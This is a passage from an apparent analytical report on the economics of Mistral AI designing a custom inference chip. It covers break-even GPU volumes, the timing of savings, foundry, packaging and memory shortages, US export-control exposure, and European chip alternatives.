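Half is probably a fair guess for a company that trains its own models and rents out part of its hardware. On that guess, a chip at r = 0.6 would pay for itself once the fleet reached about 320 megawatts, so it would not recover its cost at 200 megawatts but would at 1 gigawatt. A chip at r = 0.8 would need a fleet of about 140 megawatts.

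Mistral's business could grow a lot without changing these numbers, because most of its customers run its models on hardware they buy or rent themselves, and the tokens they generate there don't help repay the cost of designing a Mistral chip.

### When the savings would arrive

The table counts every suitable GPU in the fleet, but a custom chip saves the $60,000 only when it replaces a GPU that Mistral has not bought yet.

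This rules out most of the 200 megawatts planned for 2027. Even at OpenAI's pace, a project that started in January 2027 wouldn't deliver chips in large numbers until mid-2030. OpenAI also began preparing earlier than its hiring dates suggest. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI to design “inference AI” chip with Broadcom and TSMC* (2024) reports that by October 2024 OpenAI had been planning a custom chip for around a year. That puts the start of planning about four years before large-scale production in late 2027.

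If Mistral kept to its timetable, it would have ordered GPUs for most of its gigawatt by 2030. Demand for a custom chip would then come from the last additions and from replacing old hardware. Suppose Mistral reaches 1 gigawatt and replaces a fifth of its 314,000 GPUs, about 63,000, every year. A custom chip could take over the work of half of those, about 31,000 a year. If a design stays competitive for two years, it can replace about 63,000 GPUs in total, far fewer than the 157,000 in the table.

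After those two years, Mistral has to pay for another design. Some costs will be lower the second time because it already has a team and much of the software. Meta plans a new generation of chips about every six months. At the purchase rate in this example, a design that lasted six months would replace only 16,000 GPUs, too few to repay its cost even at r = 0.8.

Mistral would also have to wait for the savings. Suppose it spends the money around 2028, on average, and saves on GPU purchases around 2031. If its investors want a return of 10% a year, Mistral has to save about $666 million to justify spending $500 million. The break-even volume rises from 22,000 to 30,000 at r = 0.8, and from 50,000 to 67,000 at r = 0.6.

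With the full $1 billion for chip, software and systems, those figures double to 59,000 GPUs for a good chip and 133,000 for a mediocre one. At 1 gigawatt, the good chip would then just about pay for itself, while the mediocre one would recover less than half of its cost. If the good chip also used only 60% as much power as a GPU, it would have to replace only about 48,000 GPUs to break even.

Mistral would have little room for delay. According to Reuters, as summarised in Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters*, a tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and typically takes about six months. At r = 0.8, Mistral would save about $700 million a year on GPU purchases. If a second tape-out used up six months of the design's two competitive years, Mistral would lose about $350 million in savings, many times the cost of the masks. A chip that never reached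 customers would recover none of its cost. Microsoft's first chip did little useful work and Meta dropped its first inference chip, so Mistral should probably budget for two designs to get one that works.

### Cheaper and better alternatives

The example assumes the GPU costs $60,000. If Nvidia cut the price by a quarter, to $45,000, the saving at r = 0.8 would shrink from $22,500 to $7,500, and the break-even volume would triple to 67,000. At r = 0.6, the chip would never repay its design cost. A cheaper accelerator from another company, such as Trainium3, would have the same effect, because g should be the cost of the best hardware Mistral could buy.

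Better GPUs are at least as much of a problem. Vera Rubin was 95% faster than the GB300 in an industry benchmark, so a chip that produced 0.8 times as many tokens as a GB300 would produce only 0.41 times as many as a Vera Rubin GPU. If we again assume that the newer GPU costs 30% more, g is $78,000 and the saving is less than $5,000 per GPU. Mistral would then have to replace about 103,000 GPUs to recover the design cost, more than it would replace in two years at 1 gigawatt.

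Vera Rubin is the relevant comparison for the capacity Mistral is adding now, but a chip that arrived in 2030 would compete with a newer GPU. Its designers would have to aim for 0.8 times the output of that GPU, which Nvidia would probably not have announced when they started.

These calculations assume Mistral can buy as many GPUs as it wants. In the CNBC interview, Mensch said that there were "not enough chips" and not enough memory. If Nvidia couldn't deliver, a custom chip might let Mistral sell tokens that it otherwise couldn't produce, and the income from those tokens could far exceed the saving on hardware. But Mistral would also need foundry capacity and high-bandwidth memory for its own chip, and would be a small customer for both.

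### Capacity that may not get built

The favourable results depend on Mistral building its gigawatt. At Mensch's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, the €4 billion Mistral is investing in data centres would pay for about 92 megawatts, less than half of the 2027 target. Landlords such as EcoDataCenter can pay for buildings, lenders can finance the GPUs, and Microsoft's contract brings in income, so Mistral doesn't have to provide all the money itself. But it would still need many times what it has raised so far.

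Electricity supply could also delay Mistral's data centres. Mensch told CNBC that Europe has a very good grid and that building data centres of hundreds of megawatts there is fairly easy, but The Next Web points to scarce grid connections, planning delays and skills shortages. Building partners can also change their plans. Laurent cites a Bloomberg report that Fluidstack, which was due to help equip Bruyères-le-Châtel, has revised its French plans in favour of the United States.

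If Mistral reached only 500 megawatts by 2030, its design would replace about 31,000 GPUs in two years instead of 63,000. A chip at r = 0.8 would still repay $500 million, but only just after the cost of waiting. It would recover only about half the cost of the full $1 billion programme and its financing. Mistral would have to commit much of the money around 2028, before it knew which outcome it faced.

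Where Mistral adds capacity also affects how many of its own chips it could use. The Next Web reports that the 1.4-gigawatt campus planned by Mistral, Bpifrance, MGX and Nvidia could start in 2028. If much of Mistral's growth happened there, it would be in a joint venture with Nvidia, the supplier it wanted to replace, and the campus would probably use Nvidia's GPUs.

### Sharing the design or selling the chip

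OpenAI can spread the cost of a design over far more chips than Mistral can. Its agreement with Broadcom covers 10 gigawatts and both 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre designs, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). At Jalapeño's 1.25 kilowatts per chip, 10 gigawatts would power 8 million chips. Even three designs at $500 million each would add less than $200 per chip, compared with about $6,400 for a Mistral design that replaced 63,000 GPUs at r = 0.8.

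Mistral could narrow that gap by sharing a design with another company. If a partner paid half of the $500 million, Mistral's break-even volume would fall to 11,000 GPUs at r = 0.8 and 25,000 at r = 0.6. Both are below the 31,000 GPUs that a design could replace in two years at 500 megawatts, so even a mediocre chip could repay Mistral's share without the full gigawatt. But the partners would have to agree on how much memory and networking the chip needed, and a compromise might lower r for both. If r fell from 0.8 to 0.65, Mistral would have to replace 18,000 GPUs instead of 11,000, which would cancel most of the benefit.

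A design partner could also pay more of the design cost upfront and recover it by charging more for each chip. If Mistral paid only $200 million for the design but $36,000 per chip, it would break even at r = 0.8 after replacing about 13,000 GPUs. At r = 0.6 it would save nothing, because enough chips to do one GPU's work would cost $60,000, the same as the GPU. This would protect Mistral if it needed fewer chips than expected, but leave it worse off if the chip were mediocre.

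Selling the chip would add volume from outside. If Mistral sold S chips at a profit of m each, the formula would become

N = (F − S × m) ÷ (g − a/r)

If Mistral sold outside buyers 20,000 chips at a profit of $10,000 each, that would cover $200 million of the design cost. Mistral would then have to replace 13,000 of its own GPUs at r = 0.8, or 30,000 at r = 0.6. The obvious buyers are the companies that already run its models on their own hardware, whose purchases would count towards the volume. Singtel, which is installing Mistral's cloud platform on its own machines, is the kind of customer that might buy thousands.

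But outside buyers would expect the chip to run other developers' models and to come with spare parts, technical support and several years of software updates. Mistral would have to pay for all this before it earned the $10,000. It would also compete for those customers with Google, Amazon and its main supplier, Nvidia.

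## Which suppliers Mistral would still need

When Mistral buys a GPU, Nvidia has already arranged the design, manufacture, memory and assembly. To make its own chip, Mistral would have to arrange all this itself or pay a design partner to do it. This would reduce its dependence on Nvidia but make it rely more on Nvidia's suppliers. Most of the companies involved are American, Taiwanese or Korean, and several can't fill the orders they already have.

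### The supply chain of a custom chip

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA sell most of the software that engineers use to design chips. The first two are American, while Siemens EDA has a German owner and its headquarters in Oregon. In May 2025 the US government told all three to stop selling design software to China without a licence. All three complied until the government withdrew the order about five weeks later, so buying from a European-owned supplier does not guarantee access.

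Mistral could license processor cores from Arm. It could also license from Synopsys or Cadence the links that connect a chip to its memory and to other chips. Its design partner would supply other circuits.

After the foundry makes the processor, another production line mounts it next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base, so that data can move quickly between them. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS. The finished chips then need a network to connect them. Broadcom sells switches for this, and Nvidia licenses its NVLink connections for use with other companies' chips. Using NVLink would save Mistral some engineering but keep its racks dependent on Nvidia's technology.

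| Step | Main suppliers | Position in Europe | How US export rules could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Siemens is German, but its chip software business is based in the US | Directly |
| Licensed circuits | Arm, Synopsys, Cadence | Arm is British, so outside the EU | Directly to American circuits |
| Design partner | Broadcom, Marvell, MediaTek, Alchip | The Belgian research institute imec offers a smaller service | Directly, or through American software |
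| Foundry | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Intel has an advanced factory in Ireland, mainly for its own processors; ASML supplies all three | Through American software and equipment |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, ASE, Amkor | Some equipment makers, such as Besi in the Netherlands | Through American equipment |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | No manufacturer | Directly to Micron, through equipment to the others |
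| Networking | Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell | Nokia makes switches, largely around Broadcom's chips | Directly |

The US claims authority over some foreign products made with American software, technology or equipment, which every advanced foundry outside China uses. If Mistral designed a chip in Paris and TSMC made it in Taiwan, the US could still require a licence for it. The US imposed a licence requirement on Huawei in 2020, and TSMC had to stop making the phone processors Huawei had designed.

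The US has not treated France this way, and Mistral is still ordering Nvidia's newest GPUs. But the Huawei case shows that owning a design doesn't protect a company if it can't get the design manufactured.

### Foundry and packaging capacity in late 2026

TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박 (2026), *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, a Korean report of its October results call). It checked whether its customers would have enough money and electricity for their planned data centres, and still found that demand exceeded supply. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC was building (郑 (2026), *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, in Chinese). Advanced capacity was still short on 23 November, according to DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026).

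Packaging is also in short supply. In July, Wei described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight", according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that even Nvidia was short of chips that month and that some demand was moving to other foundries and packaging companies. TSMC was also considering raising CoWoS prices by 20%, according to *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (Tom's Hardware).

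A Mistral project that started in January 2027 wouldn't need much of this capacity until 2029 or 2030, and by then TSMC will have more. TSMC plans 13 advanced factories and packaging plants in Taiwan and another five or six abroad. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report with a transcript of the October call, a second Arizona factory should start 3-nanometre production in the third quarter of 2027, and an extra one in Tainan in the first half of 2028.

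### Memory

Memory may be harder to get than foundry capacity. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had allocated all their 2027 production of high-bandwidth memory and other DRAM by early August, according to 鲍, in *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”，应验“明年是存储最短缺年份”*, a Chinese report based on industry sources. Buyers typically got 60% to 70% of what they wanted. Many paid deposits, and the largest buyers signed contracts for three to five years. Some smaller buyers got memory without a long contract, but they already had an allocation for 2026, and Mistral would have no such history as a buyer of memory for its own chips.

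Samsung confirmed in October that its 2027 high-bandwidth memory had sold out and said it expected DRAM supply to remain tight in 2028, according to 凤凰网's *三星2027年HBM产能全售罄，预计2028年DRAM供应紧张* (2026). Samsung had signed long-term agreements with ten customers, was negotiating with ten more, and wanted such contracts to cover 60% to 70% of its output. *The AI Boom Is Sold Out Through 2029*, from the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion, reports that SK Hynix told investors its memory was effectively sold out through 2029. If that is right, little memory would be left for Mistral's first chips.

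High-bandwidth memory is also getting more expensive, and it could cost more than twice as much in 2027, according to industry sources cited by Han (2026) in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*. Suppose it costs $15 a gigabyte now (an assumed price) and a Mistral chip has 216 gigabytes, as Jalapeño does. Doubling the price would add $3,240 to the cost of each chip. In the earlier example, where a Mistral chip produces 0.8 times as many tokens as a GPU, the break-even volume would rise from about 22,000 GPUs to 27,000. But Nvidia's GPUs need this memory too, and if Nvidia raised the price of a 288-gigabyte GB300 to cover its own extra cost, the break-even volume would return to about 22,000.

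### Whether a small customer could get an allocation

Mistral would need only a small share of TSMC's CoWoS output. In the earlier example, a successful design would replace 63,000 GPUs over two years at 1 gigawatt, which would take about 79,000 custom chips. If each CoWoS wafer held ten chips, Mistral would need 7,900 wafers. According to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, market talk is that TSMC will produce 200,000 or more wafers a month in 2027. At that rate, TSMC would make Mistral's two-year supply in a little over a day.

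Those chips would need about 17 million gigabytes of memory. Samsung planned to supply OpenAI with up to 100 million gigabytes in the second half of 2026.

TSMC could easily fit in an order of this size, but it has little reason to prioritise one. Wei has said that TSMC does not "pick-and-choose or play favorites" among its customers, as quoted in Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*. Newcomers can still get too little capacity, because TSMC plans years ahead around customers whose needs it knows. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company also consults its customers' customers, who are mainly cloud companies. Google and Amazon can therefore give TSMC their forecasts directly. Mistral has no record of making chips, and its forecast would depend on data centres it hasn't built.

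TSMC's allocations do change, though. Nvidia and Apple still get most of its advanced capacity, but Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, recently gained more 3-nanometre capacity after taping out more AI chips, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS packaging capacity to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall, according to Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*. Amazon and AMD are large, established customers, so their gains don't show that a newcomer could do the same.

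Mistral would probably do best to order its chips through a design partner that already buys from TSMC, such as MediaTek, Marvell or Alchip. The partner could include Mistral's wafers in its own larger order. Mistral would have to pay the partner's margin, and the partner might still put a bigger customer first in a shortage.

A partner could also help with memory, but someone would have to make a long commitment. The 17 million gigabytes would cost about $255 million at $15 a gigabyte, or $510 million at twice that price, which is roughly as much as the chip design. With three- to five-year contracts, Mistral might have to sign before testing its first samples. If the chip then failed, Mistral would have to resell the memory or pay for it without being able to use it. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also notes the risk that the industry will end up with too much capacity. Mistral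 could then be paying more than the market price.

### What Samsung has promised

Samsung is the only company that could supply all three of the foundry work, packaging and memory, so Mensch's visit to its Hwaseong campus in April looked promising. An unnamed industry official told The Korea Times that Mistral seemed to want a reliable supply of chips while memory was scarce, and compared its approach to recent talks between Samsung and AMD.

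The visit is weak evidence of a chip project because the report doesn't specify which kind of memory they discussed. Mistral would have to order high-bandwidth memory separately for a chip of its own, though not for Nvidia's GPUs, which come with it already mounted. But Mistral also needs ordinary memory and storage for its other servers, and both were scarce too.

In the partnership that followed in September, Mistral is mostly the supplier and Samsung the customer. Samsung (2026) announced that it would run Mistral's models on its own premises so that sensitive manufacturing data stays there. Mensch said Mistral would help improve "how chips are designed and manufactured", meaning Samsung's chips.

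The announcement doesn't commit Samsung to making a chip for Mistral or reserving memory, wafers or packaging for it. The closest statement is that Samsung's shareholding will "support long-term technology collaboration". Neither company has announced a supply commitment since. Reports of Samsung's ten long-term memory agreements don't name the customers, so Mistral could be one of them, but that is unlikely because it has no chip of its own.

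Samsung has a commercial reason to be interested. It hopes to turn its memory sales to AMD into foundry orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD seeks 'broader partnership' with Samsung*. It might offer Mistral a similar deal, supplying some memory in return for a foundry order. That could be Mistral's best chance of getting both memory and chip production, but it would tie the design to Samsung's manufacturing process, and moving to TSMC later would mean redoing much of the physical design. Mistral would also have competition for Samsung's attention, because in September Samsung invested in a company that wants to rival Nvidia's AI chips (Farooqui, 2026, *Samsung invests in a company that wants to rival NVIDIA AI chips*).

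### What ASML can do

ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025 for about 11% of the company, and its chief financial officer joined Mistral's strategic committee. ASML also agreed to use Mistral's models in its products and research. The agreement gave Mistral a large industrial customer but no access to chip production.

ASML couldn't easily provide that access anyway. It sells machines to foundries and memory makers, which decide whose chips to make. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are among its largest customers, and ASML would be reluctant to press them on behalf of Mistral, which buys no machines. It could still help with advice and introductions, which would be valuable because Mistral has no chip team.

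### Mensch's case for depending on foreign chips

Mensch considers Europe's reliance on foreign chips "not that much of a problem" because every region has a reason to keep trading. In *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?*, he called the semiconductor supply chain "completely intertwined". No region can make advanced chips alone. Europe's contribution is ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

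He also argued that Europe needs data centres before it can attract chip factories. But a foundry sells to chip designers, and data-centre owners buy from those designers. Chips are easy to ship, so a data centre in Sweden can use chips from Taiwan. When Wei announced another $100 billion for Arizona in July, he said it would support demand from TSMC's "leading US customers", and he thanked American governments for their support. By that logic, European chip designers would do more to attract a foundry than European data centres.

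A European chip factory would also need a very large market, with orders for many kinds of chip besides GPUs. If one wafer yields enough processors for 25 GPUs, the 314,000 GPUs in Mistral's hypothetical gigawatt would need about 12,600 wafers, which a factory making 20,000 a month could produce in less than three weeks. Mensch expects Europe to spend a little over $1 trillion on AI in the next five years. Even if all of that went into data centres at his estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, the GPUs would keep such a factory busy for only about a year.

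### If Washington restricted chips

The most serious objection to Mensch's position is that the US could restrict chips as it restricted two Anthropic models in June. Landauro and Howcroft link the June decision to Europe's push for technological independence. Mensch had warned before then that a company can't know what will happen if its AI provider is subject to foreign legal constraints, and Nvidia is subject to such constraints too.

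Mensch would probably reply with the comparison he made in the interview between AI and energy, where a country imports some of its sources but also produces its own power. On this view, GPUs are imported equipment and tokens are the power. The comparison works well in the short term. If the US cut off access to a model that runs in American data centres, European customers could lose it the same day, whereas the GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel would keep working for years.

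But a ban on new deliveries would put at risk the roughly 95% of its 2030 capacity that Mistral has yet to build.

Mensch also said that every country should have "enough leverage" to take part in AI without "unfair dependencies". ASML gives Europe some leverage, but the Dutch government controls the company's export licences, and Mistral would have no say in those decisions. Withholding machines would take effect slowly, since foundries could keep using the ones they have, at least until they needed parts or repairs. ASML also gets important components from the US, including the light sources for its most advanced machines, so the US government has leverage over it too.

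Mensch complained that the money Europe pays for American digital services funds research in the US, which makes Europe more dependent each year. The same is true of the money it pays for GPUs, which is another reason it's hard to justify treating chips and digital services differently. Mistral's 314,000 GPUs would cost about $19 billion at $60,000 each, and much of that would be profit that Nvidia could spend on research. Europe earns money back by selling ASML's machines, as Mensch might answer, but those sales don't reduce Mistral's bill.

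A custom chip would keep some of that money in Europe. It would also help Mistral if Nvidia gave other customers priority. It would do little against an American export ban, because the US government could stop the foundry from making the chip.

### European chips as an alternative

Several European companies are developing AI chips that Mistral could buy. The closest match is VSORA, near Paris, which announced the tape-out of its Jotunn8 inference chip in October 2025 and planned to offer development boards and servers in early 2026. The chip has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, as much as a GB300. The SemiAnalysis benchmarks discussed earlier don't include it, so its cost per token is unproven.

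Axelera AI, in the Netherlands, sells chips for cameras, robots and small servers. It has an EU grant of up to €61.6 million to develop a data-centre inference chip called Titania, and raised more than $250 million in February 2026. Openchip, in Barcelona, is developing an accelerator in the same EU programme. SiPearl, another French company, taped out Rhea1 in 2025, but it is a CPU for supercomputers and couldn't replace a GPU.

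Buying one of these companies might be quicker than building a team. VSORA reached tape-out after a $46 million funding round in April 2025. Its full costs aren't public, but they were probably far below the $500 million that industry sources give for an ambitious chip. If Mistral could get a good design for $100 million, its break-even volume at 0.8 would fall from 22,000 GPUs to about 4,400. That depends on the chip reaching 0.8 with Mistral's models, which Mistral could test before making an offer.

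However, a European designer wouldn't give Mistral a European supply chain. TSMC makes Jotunn8, and the chip's memory has to come from one of the same three manufacturers. American export rules could therefore apply to the chip much as they would to Mistral's own design.

EU policy is unlikely to change this by 2030. The European Chips Act of 2023 set a target of 20% of world chip production by that year, but the European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission forecast only 11.7%. Intel cancelled its plan for an advanced factory in Magdeburg in July 2025, although Germany had offered about €10 billion in aid. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden is going ahead, but it will make older chips for cars and industrial equipment. Its most advanced process will be 12-nanometre, several generations behind what Mistral would need.

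The EU also helps small and medium-sized companies get design software and licensed circuits. These companies must have fewer than 250 employees, and Mistral had four times that many in May, so it might have to work with a start-up to benefit.

The EU could do more to support a European chip by buying it. In 2025 the Commission proposed up to five "AI gigafactories", large data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Reserving a tenth of those chips for European designs would create a market for up to 50,000, enough to bring Mistral noticeably closer to the volume it needs to break even.
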